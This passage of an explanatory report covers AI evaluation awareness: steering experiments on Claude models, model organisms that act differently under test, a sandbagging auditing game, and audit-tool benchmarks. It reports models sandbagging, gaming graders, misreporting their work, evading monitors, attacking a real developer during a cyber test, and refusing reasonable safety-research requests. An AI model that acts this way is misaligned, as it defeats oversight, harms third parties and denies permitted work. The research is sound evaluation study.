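To find out whether recognizing a test affected the model's conduct, the researchers used steering to weaken 14 directions in its activity. Ten were features from the sparse autoencoder, including the four that had grown most notably. The other four came from pairs of short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers tuned the steering strength by hand, looking for a visible effect that did not make the output incoherent.

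| Test | Mentions of a test, normal model | Misconduct, normal model | Highest misconduct with suppression | Misconduct, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less, but suppressing only some of them led to misconduct. Most of the misconduct rates were 5 per cent or lower. With 100 prompts, a rise from zero to one or two cases could easily be chance. A rise from zero to eight is less likely to be chance, because if suppression made no difference, all eight cases would occur under suppression only once in 256 times. However, this was the largest effect among 14 attempts, and with that many attempts a large chance result is more likely.

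The comparison with random features is more convincing. When the researchers suppressed ten random features at the same strength as the others, the model mentioned tests somewhat less but never misbehaved. In another experiment, with 50 of the improvised audits, suppressing either the feature for fake or suspicious content or the direction from the "fictional" and "real" prompts increased several kinds of misconduct well beyond the range that random features produced.

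### Hidden tendency or side effect

The random directions show that a strong disturbance does not by itself make Sonnet 4.5 misbehave, but the chosen directions may still represent more than the recognition of tests. A random feature usually has nothing to do with the scenario, whereas a feature for fake or suspicious content could also help the model notice a fraudulent request from a real customer. Weakening that feature might remove ordinary caution that the model would have in deployment. A stricter control would use features that are active in these scenarios but unrelated to tests. The random features were also a fair comparison only for the chosen features, not for the four directions from paired prompts, which the researchers scaled differently.

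In one honeypot test, the model plays an assistant that has been leaking a company's techniques to students, and learns from emails that it could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a trace. Without steering, it firmly refused to delete the evidence and did not mention a test. When the researchers suppressed the direction in its activations that distinguishes testing from conversation, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that unstated awareness of being tested contributed to the refusal. But the steered model never discussed the deletion, which is unusual for Claude models that misbehave without steering. Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have damaged the model's reasoning instead.

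The misconduct in the audits was also mostly passive. In one scenario, the model managed a mine and discovered that toxic runoff was poisoning people downstream. The normal model recognised the scenario as a test and refused to take part, while the steered model kept production going and treated the harm as an acceptable trade-off. Suppression made the model go along with harmful instructions and leading situations, but the model showed no sign of a hidden goal. Anthropic suggests that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles.

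The researchers also examined the four features without steering. They collected ten responses to each honeypot from an earlier version of the model, which mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. Among the responses that did not mention a test, the features' activity predicted misconduct slightly better than chance. This supports the idea that the features restrain the model in normal operation, but they explained very little of the variation in misconduct.

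The earlier version also reacted more strongly to suppression, and in some conditions it misbehaved more than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that later training improved the model's conduct in ways unrelated to test recognition. That is plausible, but suppression may also have removed less awareness from the final version than from the earlier one. Suppression along nearly every direction made the earlier version stop mentioning tests altogether.

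If suppression shows how Sonnet 4.5 would behave when it didn't suspect a test, most of its improvement over Sonnet 4 on the honeypots could depend on recognising tests. On research sabotage, only a small part of the improvement could, because Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in only a few per cent of cases even when steered, compared with more than 40 per cent for Sonnet 4.

### Claude Opus 4.6

The next year's Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5 in the institute's scenarios, but identified them better when asked. Anthropic printed the institute's results in the system card:

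| Model | Mentions a test unprompted | Picks the test from a pair | Recognises a single test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 62% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.0% | 72% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3% | 80% | 45.5% |

The 80 per cent that O'Brien cites for Opus 4.6 is how often the model correctly picked which of two conversations was the test, where guessing would give 50 per cent. When it was shown tests one at a time, it recognised fewer than half of them.

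Apollo received one version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. Its preliminary tests found no extreme misconduct, but the model often said that it was being tested. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it decided that it could learn little about the model's conduct without substantial further experiments, which would have taken too long. It asked readers not to count its testing as evidence for or against the model. The model voiced this awareness much more often in Apollo's tests than in the institute's, probably because the scenarios differed, so a low rate in one set of tests does not mean that the model will be unsuspecting in another.

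Anthropic repeated the suppression experiments with better controls. It scaled all the directions the same way and derived the random ones, like the test-related ones, from paired prompts, such as one sentence about a train arriving at a station and another about a train leaving it. Of the four test-related directions, only the one contrasting testing with conversation clearly affected the improvised audits. Suppressing it made Opus 4.6 misbehave more than Opus 4.5 normally did, though less than Sonnet 4.5. The increase was largest for requests to help with misuse and for harmful instructions from the company deploying the model. Misconduct stayed near zero for blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes.

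Anthropic gives two interpretations. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in deployment than the tests suggest. Or checking for a test may be part of how it recognises any attempted misuse, in which case it would have the same protection against real criminals. Suppressing the same direction during real misuse attempts could help decide between them. If this made the model as compliant as it did in the tests, the direction would represent a caution that the model also has in deployment.

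The same experiments tested whether Opus 4.6 was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Suppressing test recognition did not change its scores on two sets of questions about practical laboratory work in biology, so the results gave no sign of sandbagging.

Opus 4.6 also suspected tests in situations that could arise in ordinary work. Anthropic describes it wondering whether it was being tested when a database was empty and when it had to prove a false theorem. Mistaking real use for a test could also change its conduct there.

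It also sometimes refused to help make tests more realistic. When asked to write a program that would disguise test prompts as real use, it objected that this would undermine safety evaluations. It refused 14 per cent of a set of reasonable requests for help with safety research, down from about 60 per cent for the Claude 4.5 models.

### Awareness that the model does not state

To estimate how often Opus 4.6 suspected a test without mentioning it, Anthropic trained a copy of the model, called an activation oracle, to describe activations in words. Anthropic applied the oracle to 50 randomly chosen points in each response to a blackmail scenario and counted a response as aware if any of the descriptions mentioned an evaluation. By this measure, unstated awareness was very common. Steering nearly eliminated the model's remarks about tests, but the oracle still found unstated awareness in many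 responses.

Flagging a response when just one of 50 descriptions mentions a test makes false alarms likely. If the oracle had an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly mentioning a test at each point, this rule would flag about 40 per cent of responses from a model that did not suspect a test. The oracle is also a capable language model, so it may infer from the fictional company and the opportunity for blackmail that the scenario is a test, even if Opus 4.6 had not.

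Anthropic added a comparison with real use for Claude Mythos Preview, the model it restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. It removed audits that openly mentioned evaluation, then used a similar tool just before each of the model's replies. Of these replies, 83.0 per cent showed no awareness of a test, 9.4 per cent were unclear and 7.6 per cent showed awareness. O'Brien divides the 7.6 per cent into 6.5 per cent with internal signs only, 0.8 per cent with a stated suspicion only and 0.3 per cent with both.

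The tool found awareness of being tested in seven of about 2,700 replies (0.3 per cent) from coding sessions inside the company, and the model never mentioned a test. Whatever the tool detects was therefore more than twenty times as common in audits. But the coding sessions were ordinary work, and Anthropic notes that the model might falsely suspect a test more often in real situations with higher stakes.

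Mythos Preview stated a suspicion in 1.1 per cent of the audit replies, but the tool found internal signs in only about a quarter of these. This may be partly because the model sometimes became suspicious while writing, after the point that the tool examined. The share of single replies also understates how much of an audit is affected, because a conversation contains many replies, and about 29 per cent of conversations showed unstated awareness at least once.

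In one of these conversations, Mythos Preview worked for a fictional credit union and gently offered a crisis line to a customer whose questions hinted at suicide. In its written reasoning, the model treated the customer as someone who might be in distress, while the tool's descriptions referred to an AI safety test. The response was good in either case, and Anthropic found no obvious difference in conduct between the kinds of scenario that aroused much suspicion and those that aroused less.

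Suppressing test recognition in an early version of Mythos Preview again led to moderately more misconduct, mainly help with misuse. Misconduct remained below the normal level of Opus 4.6, and no case of deception scored above 4 out of 10 for severity. One of the three directions Anthropic used came from prompts about an agent that behaves differently when nobody is watching. That direction contains information about good and bad conduct as well as about tests, so its effect is weaker evidence about the role of test recognition.

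Awareness of grading also appeared in training. Mythos Preview once used macros, a form of automation its instructions had forbidden, and added a label to its work saying it had not. Its text never mentioned a grader, but the tool's descriptions of its activity referred to misleading a grader. Anthropic did not test whether these internal signs influenced the model's behaviour. Digital Applied (2026), citing the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that about 24 per cent of training episodes in coding tasks prone to such tricks contained hidden awareness of grading. This awareness affected how the model presented its work but not the code.

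Anthropic has since reported rising awareness of tests in other models. It found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models and could largely distinguish them from real use internally, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an AI investigator examined the model's internal activity in each audit, and a judge scored the result for awareness of tests from 1 to 10. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audits scored 6 or more, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

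A score of 6 means that the investigator linked the awareness to a particular choice the model made, so it is not comparable with the figures for Mythos Preview, which counted awareness whether or not it influenced anything. A judge's opinion that awareness shaped a choice is also weaker evidence than an experiment that removes the awareness and observes the result. Anthropic's guidelines ask Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. cheema objects that readers cannot use the 43 per cent figure to check whether it does, because Anthropic says little about whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

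### One added line

Changing a model's prompt can change its beliefs about whether it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tried this with a honeypot that lets a model cheat at a task. Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, took the forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. After peralice added an opening line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line reduced Claude Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent.

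The lower starting rate of Fable 5.2 may also have depended on suspicion. Suppose that it cheats in 7 per cent of runs whenever it thinks someone is measuring its behaviour, and that it already thought so in 46 per cent of the runs without the extra line. Its rate in the remaining runs would have to be 57 per cent for the average to be 34, since

0.46 × 7 + 0.54 × 57 = 34.

An unsuspecting Fable 5.2 would then cheat as often as Fable 5.1 did. But if Fable 5.2 was not suspicious when the line was absent, the fall from 57 to 34 per cent was a real improvement. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities because it did not measure how often the model was suspicious.

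peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The test was expensive, so it covered only one change to the prompt, chosen because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier work. The line was also blatant and unlike anything in normal use. A model could take a statement that someone is measuring its behaviour as a hint to behave well, without drawing any conclusion about whether its actions have real consequences. The post first described Fable 5.2 as very paranoid, but peralice changed the title after a reader's comment and became less sure of that description.

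Other results in the post suggest that the model was honest only in certain situations. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs across a set of honeypots, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5. Some cheating runs looked innocent at first because the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. In a published programming task, Fable 5.2 did exploit a flaw that was accidental rather than planted as a trap. peralice thinks Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and takes advantage of weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5 does. If so, an auditor who used only honeypots would overestimate the improvement.

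*Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes related reasoning by Fable 5.2 during training. The model knew a published answer was wrong but suspected the answer key listed it as correct. It considered whether to answer honestly or give the answer that would score, and sometimes deliberately did the latter.

### An attack on real people

A model could also behave worse when it recognises a test, if it concludes that nobody will get hurt. This possibility became important after an incident in July 2026, during cyber tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* reports that in 10 of 122 runs, AI agents took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5.

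Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The developer refused the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In its technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), the institute says the attempts were unsuccessful and caused no known harm. The model had internet access and ran without its usual cyber safeguards, conditions that the institute says do not reflect commercial use.

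In October 2026, the institute reported on a replay of the scenario in which it told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. The result counts against the explanation that the model took the developer for part of the exercise. Anthropic called the conduct a severe form of dishonesty.

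The replay is good evidence that the model did not act as it did because it lacked this information. It does not fully rule out the excuse, because Mythos 5 may have taken the statement for part of the fiction. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The institute's results therefore do not show how much of these models' restraint would remain in a real attack.

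The two experiments do not contradict each other. Fable 5.2 was told that someone was measuring its behaviour, while Mythos 5 was told that its victim was real. A model could change its behaviour in response to the first fact but not the second. This would be worrying, because the model would behave well for examiners without being more careful with people it could harm. However, no single model has shown both responses in these experiments, and cheating on a programming task is much milder than attacking a stranger.

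### When a model notices the steering

An auditor who changes the prompt can't be sure the model believes the new prompt. Steering avoids this problem by altering the model's internal activity directly, but the model may notice the change. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers studied this by adding the activity pattern for a concept to a Claude model and asking whether it detected an inserted thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an inserted thought and correctly named the concept in about a fifth of trials.

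The researchers had told the model what they might do, which made noticing easier, and a model under audit gets no such warning. But the experiment used an older model, and a stronger one might notice more. If a stronger model took the disturbance as a sign that it was being tested, suppressing its awareness of being tested would be partly self-defeating, and the auditor would underestimate its misconduct. This could be one reason Opus 4.6 still showed unstated awareness after steering, although the steering may also have been too weak. Anthropic could not make it much stronger without getting garbled or otherwise unusual output.

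Random directions also help with this problem. If they disturb the model as much as the test directions do, they should make it equally suspicious, so any difference between their effects needs another explanation. They cannot show how the model would behave if nothing had made it suspicious. To check that, researchers need a model deliberately trained to have a hidden behaviour they already know. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training several such models to act differently in tests.

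### Why Anthropic uses other evidence too

Anthropic does not treat good conduct in tests as sufficient evidence that a model is safe, and its case for Sonnet 4.5 also drew on the model's behaviour in real work. Before release, an older Claude model checked about a tenth of Sonnet 4.5's actions in coding sessions by Anthropic staff. It found no more concerning behaviour than with earlier models, and no attempts to hide the rare cases it caught. The work was mostly routine engineering, where a model has few opportunities for serious misconduct.

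Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 combines the results of its conduct tests with arguments that dangerous hidden goals are unlikely, given experience with earlier models and the incentives in training, and that the model lacks the ability to undermine the tests. The report discusses evaluation awareness as part of the second argument. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview similarly covers monitoring during training, patterns of use, and the model's ability to keep secrets and to reason without revealing it.

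It has become harder to argue that Claude models are unable to escape detection by misbehaving only rarely. Anthropic asked Sonnet 4.5 to produce a forbidden word at least once, but rarely enough to escape a check of 10 per cent of its outputs. Neither Sonnet 4.5 nor any earlier Claude model in the comparison could do this reliably over more than 1,000 outputs. Anthropic had little confidence in Opus 4.6's results on the same test because it had not managed to get the model to perform at its best. It had no replacement test ready.

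In another test, models had to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor that could read their reasoning. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 completed the side task undetected in 18 per cent of attempts, more than any earlier Claude model, although it had been instructed to try.

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic explained that it had become less certain about its models because of recent disclosures about how models had acted during cybersecurity evaluations. It repeats this explanation in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low" instead of "very low". The rating was still "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November, and thezvi tentatively agrees with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The institute had designed its July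 exercise to measure hacking ability, not conduct, and the open internet connection allowed Mythos 5 to reach real targets.

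## Language models deliberately trained to act differently under test

Anthropic could not check its steering results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because nobody knows how that model behaves when it does not suspect a test. Researchers can check steering on a model they have trained to have a known hidden behaviour. Like the scaffolded classifier of 2020, such a model can follow one rule in tests and another in real use.

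### A harmless habit

For *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua, Qin and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when tested. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026), the model writes Python type hints in evaluations but not in deployment, and it treats any interaction with a certain fictional evaluation company as an evaluation. Type hints are notes in a program that state what kind of value a variable holds, such as a whole number. Python ignores them when it runs the program, so the habit does no harm. Researchers can also count type hints without judging whether an answer was dishonest or dangerous.

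The steering direction came from pairs of prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Steering the model towards deployment made it write fewer type hints, bringing it closer to its known behaviour in real use. However, this model had learned to associate tests with a cue the researchers planted.

Donnelly and colleagues built a model that recognises tests without a planted cue. They trained Qwen3.5 27B, an open-weight model, on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to stop discussing tests or the symbol in its written reasoning. The § was meant to show which prompts the model took for tests.

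The table shows how often the § appeared. The prompt always told the model that it belonged to the fictional family, and in three of the columns it also described the situation.

| Benchmark | No description | "Evaluation" | "Deployment" | "Not an evaluation" | Steered towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 0.1% | 90.6% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9% | 99.8% | 97.9% | 0.5% | 79.1% |
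| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 63.2% | 83.3% | 61.0% | 0.9% | 37.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 7.6% | 0.2% | 0.9% |

Telling the model that it was deployed had almost no effect on how often it used the symbol on exam questions, but telling it that this was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the symbol. Donnelly and colleagues point out that the two statements are not equivalent, because someone can evaluate a deployed model. Steering along Hua and colleagues' direction reduced the symbol more than the "deployment" statement on all 14 benchmarks compared, but less than the "not an evaluation" statement on ten of them.

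On TruthfulQA, the steered model still marked 79 per cent of its answers, so an auditor who assumed that steering had restored deployment behaviour would have been wrong about most of them. The same assumption could also be wrong for Sonnet 4.5.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) likewise reports that, in two models, current steering methods balanced effects and side effects no better than plain prompting. But a model that distrusted its examiners might doubt its prompt, which Donnelly and colleagues' model had no reason to do.

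The § also doesn't reliably show what the model recognises. It tended to appear on prompts that looked like exam questions but not on requests that looked like traps. On HarmBench it appeared in 5 per cent of answers, although the original model had suggested in 14 per cent of its responses that the user might be testing it. On two sets of agentic tasks, it appeared at most 6.3 per cent of the time, even when the prompt stated that the task was an evaluation.

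### Reading recognition from activations

Donnelly and colleagues used the § to test methods for detecting unstated awareness in a model's activations. They built each method on the original model so that it could not learn to detect the symbol itself, then applied it to the planted model's activations from before that model wrote a §.

None of the methods was reliable. The best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks, and the best activation oracle reached 0.632. The Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words the model is likely to produce, reached 0.717 when Donnelly and colleagues used it to look for words about evaluation. They picked the best versions after seeing the results, so an auditor would probably do worse.

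The scores also varied between benchmarks. The Jacobian lens reached 0.821 on real conversations, but the best probe did no better than chance on two sets of prompts designed to study evaluation awareness. On BBH, the first word of the prompt alone gave an AUROC of 0.973, so a high score there is little evidence of recognition.

Hua and colleagues' direction was the best one for steering, but its median AUROC as a detector was only 0.485. Adding a direction to a model's activations can therefore change its behaviour even if measuring that direction does not predict the behaviour. An auditor who has successfully steered a model with a direction still has to test that direction separately before using it as a detector.

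### A sandbagging game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested human auditors as well as their tools. The UK's AI Security Institute ran the auditing game with researchers from Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. One team prepared five models. Two sandbagged on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password, which let the team prove that these models could do better. The other three did not sandbag, but two of them had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might mislead an auditor.

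A second team, the auditors, had to find the sandbagging models. They received the models' weights, their results on a set of capability tests, and a smaller model they knew to be honest. They could also change any prompt. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours but could not train the models. In the second, they had another 80 hours and could train the models on up to sixteen worked solutions. The table gives their estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

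| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | sandbags on a hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | honest | 95% | 95% |

The auditors were counted as correct if they rated a sandbagging model at least 90 per cent likely to be sandbagging, or an honest one at most 50 per cent likely. They were correct about one model after the first phase and two after the second. They wrongly accused all three honest models at first and two of them at the end. Calling all five models honest without investigating would have been correct for three.

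The auditors' report on the first phase recommended Cedar as the only model fit for deployment. They most suspected Yew, which was a copy of the honest model they were using for comparison, padded to look larger. Their estimates may overstate their confidence, because they could win only by giving high figures to the sandbagging models. Even so, they falsely accused honest models despite having far more access than most outside examiners get.

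In an earlier practice game, the other team made little effort to mislead the auditors, who caught one of two sandbagging models and accused no honest ones.

### What exposed the sandbagging models

Reading transcripts did not expose Cedar, because its mistakes looked like those of an ordinary weaker model. It also produced false alarms. For example, an AI agent that compared transcripts flagged Baobab's score of 49.9 per cent on a science test as suspicious because it was so close to half.

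The auditors also tried many prompts, expecting a sandbagging model's scores to jump. Some of these prompts, such as Bible verses, should have made no difference to an honest model. But honest models often improved as much as sandbagging ones, and different models responded to different prompts.

Probes for deception did better. The auditors trained them on activations from models that had been told to play an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's probe scores were high on many tests, and no other model's were as consistent. The auditors did not trust the result enough to act on it, partly because double negatives also set off the probes. The probes gave no useful sign of Oak's sandbagging. The rules barred the other team from training models to evade internal monitors, although earlier research had shown that such training could work.

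Training was the most effective method. The auditors trained a model repeatedly on one worked solution from a test, then measured its score again. Cedar's scores rose above those it reached with the password. The auditors ran out of time to try this with Oak on the hacking test, but Taylor and colleagues did so after the game, and Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13, so the gain from training does not measure how much Oak had been underperforming.

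Training could improve honest models too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, and the comparison model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Most models became almost perfect at noughts and crosses because the opponent always played the same way, so they could repeat the winning moves. Training on other tests did not help with Oak, so an auditor has to train a model on the test it is sandbagging, without knowing in advance which test that is.

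Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than proving it. Removing it may be enough for a test of dangerous capabilities, because the auditor mainly needs to know what the model can do. The same approach doesn't work for tests of conduct, because training a model on examples of good conduct would change the tendencies the auditor is trying to measure.

### Steering models without a planted behaviour

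In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) steered three open-weight models that nobody had trained to act differently in tests. They collected passages in which a model's reasoning mentioned a possible test and trained a probe to distinguish the model's activations on those passages from its activations on others. They then edited the model's weights to strengthen or weaken the direction the probe had found.

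The experiment measured the effect with 150 pairs of harmful requests, such as forging an academic transcript for Stanford University and forging one for an invented "Test University". A model counted as complying if it filled in the form for a document-making tool. The table shows how often each model complied when its awareness of tests was weakened, left alone or strengthened.

| Model | Real names: weakened | Unchanged | Strengthened | Invented names: weakened | Unchanged | Strengthened |
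|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 28.8% | 36.2% | 56.3% | 53.0% | 69.7% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 41.8% | 20.1% | 22.2% | 68.0% | 37.5% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 9.4% | 12.0% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 20.8% | 40.2% |

QwQ and the DeepSeek model complied more when steering strengthened their awareness of being tested, perhaps because nothing real is at stake in a test. Qwen3 complied about twice as often when steering weakened that awareness, as one would expect if it behaved better under test. The same kind of test could therefore make one model look safer than it is and another look more dangerous.

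The explanation for Qwen3 is uncertain. If evaluation awareness made it comply less, strengthening that awareness should have reduced compliance, but compliance rose slightly. On another set of harmful requests, only 22.9 per cent of the unsteered model's responses mentioned a possible test. If the rate was similar here, removing those mentions could not explain the whole 30.5-point rise on invented names. Either evaluation awareness often affected Qwen3's responses without being mentioned in them, or the editing also weakened some other restraint.

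The measure of compliance also matters. Abdelnabi and Salem saw no significant change in compliance on two other sets of harmful requests, where an AI judge assessed the full answers. The form-filling test was more objective, but it could count a forged document as compliance even if the model had labelled it fictional.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) followed Hua and colleagues' approach to check whether test awareness was hiding a bias towards self-preservation. Suppressing awareness did not increase the measured bias in either of the models the researchers could steer. In Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, strengthening awareness reduced the bias from 56.7 to 39.9 per cent. The unsteered model used words suggesting awareness in only 0.8 per cent of cases, so there may have been little to suppress. Even if a model can act differently when it suspects a test, its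 suspicions may not have affected a particular result.

Donnelly and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who added or removed remarks about tests in the reasoning of open-weight models. These changes had at most small effects on the models' answers.

### What more access gives the auditor

Casper and colleagues argued that rigorous audits need more than black-box access. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how much different tools help auditors. It used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

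With ordinary chat alone, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent. In each, another model wrote many varied inputs that supplied the start of the target model's reply, had it write the user's side of a conversation, or had it continue raw text. These tools do not need access to the target's activations, but they need more control over its input than an ordinary chat window provides.

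Tools that use the model's activations helped less, and their effect depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model. For models trained on documents about their behaviour and then given the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. For models with the stronger training, they lowered it by about 4 points. Steering models towards honesty did particularly badly, with an overall success rate of 22.3 per cent, because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have.

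One planted behaviour closely resembled the 2020 scaffold. The model gave researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this by chatting with the model, and none of the white-box tools helped. When the investigator had the model write the user's side of conversations, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs with one version and 14 of 16 with another.

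These success rates also depend on the investigator's skill. In two-thirds of the runs where the investigator could have the model continue raw text without help from another model, it never did so. A more skilled investigator might succeed more often with the same access.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts in favour of a particular politician, but only when a user showed extreme views that would benefit that politician. They then varied what auditors knew about the loyalty. None of the five black-box techniques they tested revealed it when the auditor didn't know who the politician was, even if the auditor knew what kind of conversation triggered it. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best technique succeeded in at most 17 per cent of attempts. The test was small, with ten prompts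 per technique and three responses to each.

When auditors knew both the politician's name and the trigger, automated audits brought out the behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of conversations with these models. But the auditor's questions were so leading that the smallest model appeared loyal in 70 per cent of conversations even before it was trained to be. Access to the training data was more useful. An AI monitor could pick out planted examples without knowing who the politician was, although it became less precise as those examples became rarer.

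Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied the auditor's access, number of queries and computing power together. In one experiment, a company answered some queries dishonestly by returning its model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors on 1,500 small classifiers. Detectors given only the model's final decisions did no better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.50), however many queries they used. On average, adding the model's numerical score raised the AUROC by 0.08, the activations nearest the output added 0.06, and those nearest the input added 0.05.

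Activations from a single layer gave most of the improvement that came from access to activations when detecting lies by four language models. Detectors given one layer and 100 transcripts had an average AUROC of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 of detectors given 3,000 transcripts and no activations. With one layer and 3,000 transcripts, the average was 0.98, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. For measuring differences between groups, however, more queries helped more than access to activations. When a company refuses full access, an auditor may therefore be able to negotiate for one layer of activations or for more queries. This assumes that the company supplies genuine activations.

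### From planted to natural cases

A planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arose by itself. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the activations of 33 narrowly finetuned models with those of the original models. The differences often revealed the subject of the training, even when the models were processing unrelated text. Ordinary training covers many subjects and goals at once, so any trace of one unwanted tendency would probably be weaker and more mixed with others.

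In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted harmless habits, such as preferring Italian food, in small models of about a billion parameters. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that the habits were about equally strong. White-box tools still found the habits much more easily in some models than in others. Mixing examples of a habit into a normal stage of training often made it harder to find than adding it afterwards. This supports the suspicion that audits of models with planted habits are too optimistic, although the models were much smaller than those that laboratories deploy.

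Planting a behaviour can also damage the model, which makes the behaviour harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined published planted models. In one collection, the models had kept 85.7 per cent of the original's chat-quality score, and their written reasoning looked markedly different. In another, the planted behaviour was easier to find with the logit lens, a simpler relative of the Jacobian lens, in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76 across 19 models). A tool that fails on a damaged model might therefore work on an undamaged one.

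Results can carry over poorly even between staged cases. Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors on lies that models told because a prompt instructed them to. With full access and the most data, the detectors' average AUROC was 0.99 on such lies but 0.67 on other kinds. It fell to about chance for lies in which a model, faced with a harmful request, chose a different answer from its usual one. Training on more transcripts often made the detectors worse at recognising unfamiliar lies, probably because they learned details specific to the instructed lies.

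Results from the sandbagging game may also not apply to models that were never trained to sandbag. Cedar and Oak had learned when to underperform, so they did not need to reason about it. A model that developed sandbagging by itself might have to reason about when to do it, and an auditor could read that reasoning. Taylor and colleagues think today's models probably could not hide sandbagging as reliably as Cedar without similar training.

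The success of training could be just as specific to planted models. Training on one worked solution was enough to make Cedar and Oak perform well, but neither model had a goal of its own to protect. A model with a reason to hide an ability could perform well on tasks where it suspected training and keep underperforming on the others.

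## OpenAI's comparisons of model conduct in tests and in production

OpenAI's o3 model began to suspect that it was being tested, though nobody had trained it to. OpenAI had saved copies of the model at several points in training, so researchers could see when these suspicions became common. OpenAI also keeps records of its models' work in production, so it could compare their decisions there with similar decisions in tests.

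### How o3 came to suspect tests

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examined copies of o3 from one part of its reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens whatever earns a good score across many tasks. This part came before any safety training and aimed only to make the model more capable. On conduct tests, the share of responses that mentioned a possible test of alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although the training had included no tasks of that kind. The share stayed at zero on capability tests.

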